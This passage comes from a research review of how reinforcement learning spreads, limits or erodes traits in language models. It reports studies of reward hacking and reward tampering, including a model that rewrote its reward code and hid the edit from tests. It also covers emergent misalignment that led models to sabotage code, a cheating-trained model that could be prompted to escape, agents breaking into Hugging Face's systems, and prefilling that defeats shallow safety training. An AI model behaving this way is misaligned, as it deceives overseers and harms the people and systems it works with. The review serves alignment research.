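$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)+\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The covariance, called selection, is positive when the update favours responses that have the trait. If the scores don't change, the new average of $s$ is $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]$ and the old one is $\mathbb{E}[s]$. Because $\omega$ averages 1, the difference is $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s]$, which is the covariance of $\omega$ and $s$.

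The other term, transmission, covers changes in the score of the same response. It is zero for any trait visible in the text, because a response that follows a hint does so whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits measured inside the model, since training may change which activations represent a concept.

In an invented example, a model copies the hint in 20% of its attempts. In the rest, it does the sum and gets it right half the time. One update makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely, and their values of $\omega$ differ by 0.2. The update treats all correct responses alike.

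| Hints that are right | Correct attempts overall | $\omega$ if correct | $\omega$ if wrong | Share that copy after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 55% | 1.09 | 0.89 | 20.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.10 | 0.90 | 20.0% |
| 25% | 45% | 1.11 | 0.91 | 19.2% |

Copying spreads in the top row because it accompanies success more often than arithmetic does. In this example, the covariance simplifies to

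$$\Delta T=0.2\;T(1-T)\,(q_{\text{copy}}-q_{\text{sum}})$$

where the two values of $q$ are the success rates of copying and of doing the sum. A gain of 0.8 points looks harmless, but about 28 such updates would bring copying to half of all attempts if the model's arithmetic stayed the same. If its arithmetic passed 75% accuracy first, copying would begin to decline. The outcome therefore depends partly on which improves faster, the skill or the shortcut.

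Because of the factor $T(1-T)$, a trait that no response shows also can't spread, however useful it would be. This is the coverage problem again, but here it works in the trainer's favour. Soubki and colleagues confirmed it in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. They gave some responses a trait that had no effect on the reward, and varied how common it was among good responses. The trait rose where it was more common among good responses and fell where it was more common among bad ones.

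In the hint experiment, the sum of the estimated covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in hint-following. Because the equation is true by definition, this close match shows only that its terms can be estimated from samples, here about 2,000 responses for each update. Calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model, so the equation accounts for changes but doesn't forecast them, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge.

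The researchers also tracked 15 internal features of another small model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, as it trained on GSM8K word problems with rewards for correct answers. Features that accompanied correct answers before training generally became more active, and those that accompanied wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened within about five updates, but accuracy kept improving after that. The researchers froze the layers where they measured the features so that the transmission term would be zero. Freezing layers this way would often be impractical in a real training run.

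Partial credit lets this kind of selection start earlier. When every attempt in a group fails, an outcome reward scores them all the same, so it can't reinforce any trait. Partial credit scores some failed attempts higher than others, so it can reinforce whatever else those attempts do, starting with the first group. Suppose a rubric gives points for looking up the right records. Attempts with many searches will tend to earn more of those points, so the model can learn to search widely before it has completed a single task. The habit may help later or only waste time, and the early rewards don't show which.

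As one remedy, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response shows an unwanted trait. The engineer must first know which trait to look for. The penalty also needs a scorer for the trait, and a model can learn to exploit that scorer like any other.

### Which pressure is responsible?

A covariance gives the size of a change in a trait, but an engineer also needs to know what in the training caused it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) addresses this with trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. The aim is to replace qualitative arguments about how traits spread with measurements, and to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that engineers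 can remove the cause. With the hints, for instance, the cause was their accuracy, which an engineer could remove by making the hints no better than chance.

Hint-following is visible in a model's answers, but two models can give the same answers for different reasons. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) distinguishes a model's actions from its motivations. In this account, highly rewarding a behaviour makes the model more skilled at it and strengthens the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations the model might have acted on. Both effects spread to other kinds of task according to how similar they are. Redwood Research uses "motivation" for anything that helps predict a model's choices, even a rule that code should close the brackets it opens, so the word need not mean a long-term goal here.

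One motivation that worries researchers is reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about what will score well and does that. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant. The likely reason is that a narrow habit, such as copying a hint, is reinforced only in the tasks where it works, while reward-seeking can be reinforced in any task. In the toy model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. If this holds for real models, the usual advice to train on many kinds of task has a drawback. So far, this is a hypothesis supported by a simplified calculation.

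### From flattery to tampering

An older experiment reinforced cheating in steps, much as Skinner shaped pecking. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In an early task it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics, and in a later one by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then tested the model on a task it had not seen in training, where it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

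The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also changed the tests to hide the edit. A model that had not gone through the series never tampered in 100,000 trials. Rewarding milder forms of cheating had therefore led the model to sometimes try a more serious form that no one had rewarded. The rate of 0.14% is low but high enough for reinforcement learning to increase it, because if tampering earned a reward, about one in 90 groups of eight attempts would contain a case to reinforce.

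### Insecure code and its consequences

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found a much wider spread. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no such answers. In examples recounted by the blog Astral Codex Ten, the fine-tuned model suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, gave tips for making money that involved theft and violence, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

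The effect also occurs with harmless training. Astral Codex Ten describes a model that some of the same researchers trained to call birds by their 19th-century names. It began to express 19th-century opinions on other subjects, such as that a woman's place is in the home. In both cases, the training seems to have taught the model what sort of writer would produce the examples, as the persona selection model would predict.

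Some people in AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, took this as good news, because if bad behaviour spreads from a few examples, good behaviour might too. They had feared that training would instil good behaviour only in the situations it covered.

This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so the model didn't have to produce the flaws itself before learning from them, as it would in reinforcement learning. The result shows how far a narrow lesson can spread, but not how often reinforcement learning teaches such a lesson.

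### Asking for the fault

When the training prompts said the insecure code was for a cybersecurity class, a legitimate use, the model learned to write it without becoming misaligned more generally.

Bayes' rule, applied to characters as before, gives one explanation. Suppose a malicious assistant would write insecure code half the time without being asked, and a helpful one would do so 1% of the time. Each unrequested example then multiplies the odds of a malicious character by 50. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters might write it 95% of the time, so the same code does not change the odds.

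Inoculation prompting turns this into a method. The prompt requests or permits the unwanted behaviour during training, and engineers remove that instruction before deployment. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested it with reinforcement learning in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a pre-trained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, which made it more likely to try them. They then trained it on some of the coding environments Anthropic uses for its own models.

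The model learned to cheat, but it also began to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers had it work on their own project's code, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, even though it still cheated in over 99% of cases.

Inoculation prompting therefore limits what the model learns from cheating but does not stop the cheating. The model would still pass tests without doing the work, so the technique is a backup for faults in the reward that engineers have failed to find. It also requires someone to foresee the fault well enough to describe it in the prompt.

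### Cheating confined to graded tasks

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported a narrower effect, in work that Astral Codex Ten describes. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, and the incident drew attention to automatically graded training tasks that are faulty or impossible and may mainly reward cheating. To study the effect of such tasks, the researchers trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst such environments they could find.

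Hacker Opus cheated readily, including in a replica of the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack. But on alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than ordinary Opus. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape to the open internet when someone urged it to. The researchers could still get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and placing a visible grader in its environment.

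A grader thus changed what the model would do even when the request had nothing to do with passing a test. Astral Codex Ten describes this as reassuring because it suggests that the harm from graded training may stay within tasks that look graded. It is also surprising, because skills that models learn from graded tasks do carry over to everyday use. The blog's tentative explanation, which resembles the one for the cybersecurity class, is that cheating to pass a training task may have an innocent enough purpose that the model need not become malicious in general.

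This is only partly reassuring, because real work can also look graded. The model can see a grader when a programmer asks for code that passes an existing set of tests, or when a company scores its assistant's replies.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist explains the pattern by dividing misbehaviour into reflexes and goal-seeking. A reflex, such as a clickbait style of writing, needs no deliberation, and the model repeats it even when a user objects. Goal-seeking behaviour, such as the attack on Hugging Face, takes long reasoning about how to achieve a result. Nostalgebraist proposes that reflexes carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use while goal-seeking does not. The evidence is the writer's everyday experience with two recent models. There were many reports of these models cheating on benchmarks, but the writer saw only minor faults, such as overconfidence.

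John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the kind of grader matters more. As Astral Codex Ten understands his view, a model can hack an automatic grader, but it can only flatter or mislead one that applies a rubric. On this view, models correctly treat people as more like the rubric grader, so they misbehave toward people in subtler ways. If so, the choice of scorer for partial credit affects how the model later misbehaves, as well as training efficiency. Credit for passing tests may teach cheating that mostly appears around other tests, while credit from rubrics or reward models may teach habits that carry over to conversations with people.

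### Training on beneficial behaviour

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour also spreads. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. In one, a user has 50 minutes to make the lights on 620 warehouse robots look brighter for an important visitor. The criteria favour a workaround that leaves the robots' software alone, or a reversible update to a very small group of robots.

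The team replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations, and compared the result with a model trained on the ordinary mixture with the same amount of computing. On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The model with the added conversations also did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The change was a statistically significant improvement on 30 tests and a significant decline on three.

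In one test, a user who was about to stop taking a benzodiazepine and planned to be home alone asked only for calming films. The ordinary model recommended films. The other model warned that stopping suddenly could cause seizures, advised talking to a doctor or pharmacist, and then recommended films.

The tests measured some of the trained traits, including honesty and caution, so the gains partly show the model applying the same traits to new material. In a stricter test, the team added only health conversations, again as 5% of the mixture, and ran the model on 19 evaluations outside health. It did better than the ordinary model on 17 and significantly worse on one, with an average gain of 11.3 points. All the scores below run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for better behaviour.

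| Test outside health | Ordinary training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The result in the first row is the hardest to explain by the model's familiarity with the material, since training on health conversations teaches it nothing about programming tests. Even so, a score of 0.400 means the model still cheated a lot. The gain on general misalignment was small enough that it could be due to chance.

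The improvement depended on rewarding beneficial behaviour, not only on the conversations used in training. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations from all the domains, but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. That model improved significantly on none of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial behaviour improved on seven.

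The team suspected from the start that broad traits lie behind many separate behaviours. Their survey of OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, modestly supports this. The strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation in alignment test results, compared with the 15–21% expected by chance. But the average rank correlation between tests was only 0.107, which means that doing well on one test was only weakly associated with doing well on another, and that the tests mostly measure separate things.

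### How far does it spread?

These findings conflict most directly over cheating on coding tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that cheating led to sabotage and malicious reasoning, whereas Qi and colleagues found that it did not spread beyond graded tasks. Both groups worked at Anthropic and used reinforcement learning in environments where a model could cheat.

Another result from MacDiarmid and colleagues is closer to the Hacker Opus finding. After ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts, their misaligned model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when it acted on its own over many steps. Hacker Opus showed roughly the same split between conversation and other settings. Learning to cheat may therefore lead to broader misbehaviour in a model with little other training, and later training may restore good behaviour only in the situations it covers. The experiments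 still differ in the cue that separates good behaviour from bad, which was conversation for MacDiarmid and colleagues' model and grading for Hacker Opus.

Jagadeesh and colleagues' health result is harder to reconcile with a boundary of either kind, because training in conversations about health reduced cheating on coding tasks. If what a model learns from graded coding doesn't affect its conversations, one might expect the reverse to hold too. Training could carry over more in one direction than the other, for example because what a model learns from rewards for honesty applies to any task, while a trick for fooling a grader is useful only where there is a grader. But no one has tested both directions in the same model.

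A model's earlier training also affects how far a new fault spreads. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. One had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and the other had been trained on beneficial traits. The table shows how much each model's scores fell.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
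| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the bad behaviour spread much less beyond health in the model with the beneficial training. In the other model, scores outside health fell about as much as scores on health, which repeats the pattern that Betley and colleagues found with insecure code. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all, so Jagadeesh and colleagues can't tell whether the beneficial traits limited the spread or whether any long run of reinforcement learning would have done so.

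Until researchers can predict how far a learned fault will spread, the choice of safety tests matters a lot. Hacker Opus, for example, would have passed a set of alignment tests with no mention of a grade.

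## How well does the trained behaviour last?

Animals gradually lose trained behaviour once the rewards stop, a process called extinction. *Alignment Fine-Tuning* gives the example of a puppy that learns not to jump up on people but starts again at home, where nobody enforces the rule. Rewarding the opposite behaviour can undo training much faster. If a dog that has learned to leave the dinner table alone steals a whole turkey, that single large reward may wipe out the earlier training.

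Extinction usually suppresses what the animal learned without erasing it. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes how extinguished responses come back after time passes, after the animal meets the original food or shock again, or after it returns to the place where it learned. Those findings come from classical conditioning, but behaviour trained by reward also returns. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, describe resurgence, in which an old response reappears when a newer one is no longer rewarded. In fear conditioning, a response takes longer to extinguish if it was reinforced only occasionally during learning, according to *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development*.

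In 1961 Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner who trained animals for shows and advertisements, reported that trained behaviour could break down while rewards were still available. They taught raccoons to drop coins into a bank. The raccoons did this well at first, but as rewards became less frequent, they began rubbing the coins and dipping them in and out of the bank, much as wild raccoons handle food. Pigs trained to put wooden coins in a piggy bank began dropping them and pushing them through the dirt with their noses. The Brelands named this instinctive drift and called it "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory". The raccoons had no trouble putting a basketball in a basket, so the drift seems to have depended on how much the task resembled feeding.

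### What could fade in a model?

A released language model normally has fixed weights, so it can't lose a behaviour just because the rewards have stopped. Given the same text, it assigns the same probabilities to the next token after a year of use as on the first day. Its behaviour may shift during a long conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Even during reinforcement learning, a group of attempts that all earn no reward doesn't by itself weaken any behaviour.

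The risk to the trained behaviour comes from further training. When developers update a model or customers fine-tune it, each new stage of post-training can disrupt behaviour learned in earlier stages. What the base model learned in pre-training is the closest thing it has to instinct.

For models that keep learning from their users, *Alignment Fine-Tuning* suggests adding two corrections to a fixed set of weights. One would adapt quickly to the user and soon decay to zero, and the other would change and decay slowly. The fixed weights would keep either correction from fully overriding the original training.

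### How far into an answer does safety training reach?

Safety training can work mainly by changing how answers begin. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of this in Llama 2 and Gemma. On 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model will usually continue a refusal that has been started for it, so changing the first few words is enough to make it look safe.

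The team also compared the chat and base models' probabilities at each token of the same harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, so safety training had changed the model's later predictions relatively little.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to what the training contains. People who write demonstrations don't write answers that begin to comply and then refuse. Reinforcement learning can reward or penalise only what the model produces, so it never penalises the later parts of a harmful answer if the model always opens with a refusal.

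Their remedy resembles starting a model partway through a solution. They trained the chat model on 256 harmful requests, and half of the time they supplied up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, which the model learned to break off. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve its other behaviour. The model then diverged more from the base model at later tokens and became much better at recovering from a harmful start. Its win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its safety also held up better when they later trained it on harmless data, although training on harmful data could still undo its safety.

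Training on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety. Training the original Llama chat model to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With an added penalty that mainly kept the first five tokens of each answer close to their original probabilities, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. Gemma's rate barely changed even without the penalty, so the loss of safety varies a lot between models.

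Later work suggests that shallow safety training is avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the training data in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total. Between tokens 20 and 100, its average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

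*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models still detect harm deep into an answer. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn partway through an answer and read the model's activations there. These activations distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answers got longer, while those at ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. The effect of training on the output is therefore shallow, but the model may contain information about harm that its output doesn't reflect.

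### Do models return to what pre-training taught?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training tends to pull a model back toward its pretrained behaviour, which they call elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing data, since predicting text well and compressing it well amount to the same thing. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, the change in its fit to each older dataset $D_i$ is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

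$$|D_i|\;\Delta D_{KL}\big(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{D_i}\big)\approx\text{the same for every } i$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the model's distribution and $P_{D_i}$ is the dataset's. Springs joined end to end behave similarly, in that the stiffest stretches least. If pre-training used a thousand times as much data as safety training, the disturbance would change the fit to the safety data roughly a thousand times as much as the fit to the pre-training data. However, the theorem assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, whereas real training uses them one after another.

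Ji and colleagues tested this more directly by saving three versions of a model during fine-tuning and training them on one another's answers. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). The loss also depends on how predictable each version's answers are, so it is an imperfect measure of resistance to change.

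In another experiment, the team fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews wrote more positively at first, but this faded faster during the negative training, and they ended up less positive than the others. The team found the same pattern with safe and unsafe answers. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pre-training.

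*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that some training examples cause much more of this return than others. The worst are those where the safe model's predictions differ most from the training text, so developers could screen for them.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation of the pull. Suppose a model answers safely with probability $p$. Let $a_i$ be the probability that a safe answer begins with token $i$, and $b_i$ the same for an unsafe answer. If safe and unsafe answers begin with different tokens, then in the simplest version of their theory the pull on $p$ during further fine-tuning is proportional to

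$$-p\sum_i a_i^2+(1-p)\sum_i b_i^2$$

A negative pull makes safe answers less likely. The new training data also has its own effect, which is small if the data is unrelated to safety. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and unsafe answers have ten equally common openings. The pull is −0.89 if every safe answer begins the same way, but only −0.08 if safe answers also have ten equally common openings. A model should therefore lose stock refusals more easily than varied ones.

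The team tested this on two models with four sets of safety examples, ranging from a fixed template to a wide variety of styles. When fine-tuned further, models trained on narrower sets lost safety faster than equally safe models trained on broader ones, even when the later data was ordinary instructions. The diversity of the training examples may also help explain why training on many beneficial traits limited how far the effects of later training on bad medical advice spread, though that experiment didn't vary diversity.

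The formula does not refer to pre-training. The pull is away from whatever the model currently does confidently, so it should also work against bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues indeed found that models with emergent misalignment returned to normal after a few steps of training on harmless answers.

Researchers trained models toward a behaviour for different lengths of time, reversed the training until the models scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the original training. Models with more of the original training relearned the behaviour faster, so the reversal hadn't fully returned them to their earlier state. This held for safety, misalignment and the tone of film reviews. As with extinction in animals, what the models had learned remained after the behaviour disappeared, so a test of behaviour alone can miss a fault that would be easy to bring back. The experiments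 used supervised fine-tuning on models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The researchers checked whether the results fitted the theory but didn't measure the pull it describes.

### Which kind of training forgets more?

Training on a new task can also damage unrelated skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with an outcome reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task.

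With reinforcement learning, the models' scores on older skills stayed nearly the same as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning they fell, most sharply after training on mathematics. The best predictor of the loss was how far the model had moved from the original on prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

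Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one. The measure requires no data from the older tasks. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small artificial task and 71% in the language models. In the artificial task, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well.

In that task, the model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any digit of the same parity counted as correct. Suppose that, for a picture of an even digit, the original model answers "4" 40% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and an odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers the model already gives, so it tends to move the model toward 80% "4" and 20% "8". Supervised fine-tuning on examples labelled only "8" moves it to 100% "8". Both resulting models are always correct, but the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old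 is 0.69 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training reaches the fully successful policy closest to the original. Their proof measures the divergence in the opposite direction from their predictor of forgetting, but in the artificial task the proof's measure predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

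Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in using wrong answers, which Lai and colleagues had credited for the reduced forgetting. To separate the two explanations, the team compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Trains on the model's own answers | Trains on answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | Supervised fine-tuning |
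| Correct and incorrect answers | GRPO | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

The two methods in the left column preserved older skills better, whether or not they used wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning can do equally well with the right examples. In the artificial task, it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels closest to the original model's answers.

The rarer a behaviour is at first, the further the model has to move to make it certain. If forgetting depends on this distance, using partial credit to teach a rare behaviour should cause more forgetting than teaching a common one, however gradual the steps. Shenfeld and colleagues used only outcome rewards, so they didn't test this.

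### Rewards that carry no information

Besides experimenting with outcome and partial rewards, Clay and colleagues trained models with random rewards between 0 and 1 that did not depend on the answer. They used three versions of Olmo 3: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after DPO. The broad training set had 10,000 prompts, divided equally among mathematics, code and instruction following.

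The researchers tracked entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens and high when it spreads it widely. On the broad set, entropy eventually rose in all three versions, first in the base model, then in the fine-tuned model, and last in the model trained with DPO. In the fine-tuned model, it rose at about step 400, when scores for mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions all collapsed.

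The team also trained the fine-tuned model on only 100 mathematics prompts. Its entropy fell slightly, and the damage was mostly confined to mathematics:

| Test | Before | After about 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, word problems | 86% | about 32% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | about 65% | about 62% |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | about 79% | about 77% |

Random rewards can also appear to help. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved at mathematics after random-reward training on 100 mathematics prompts, as Shao and colleagues had found. After the same training on 10,000 prompts from general conversations, it hardly improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another.

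Clay and colleagues explain that, on a narrow set, a model's most common answers get rewarded most often by chance, which reinforces them whether they are right or wrong. This can't be the whole explanation if the algorithm subtracts the group average, as GRPO does, because common answers then also get more of the negative advantages. Repetition may matter more, because in a run of the same length the model trains on each prompt in the narrow set 100 times as often, which gives chance more opportunities to push it toward one answer. The two sets also differ in subject, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of breadth.

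The delays suggest that each stage of post-training makes a model's output distribution harder to disturb with random updates. Clay and colleagues expected this because each stage should make the model more certain of its answers. But they report the collapse in test scores only for the fine-tuned model, so the results don't show whether DPO also delayed the loss of skills. The results also don't show that the stages themselves were responsible, since a single long stage that made the model equally certain might have protected it just as well.

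Ji and colleagues found that more heavily trained models lose their training faster. Their finding probably differs from the result above because they trained their models toward the opposite behaviour, whereas random rewards have no consistent direction. A model can therefore keep its trained behaviour for longer under random rewards and still be easy to train back to its earlier behaviour.
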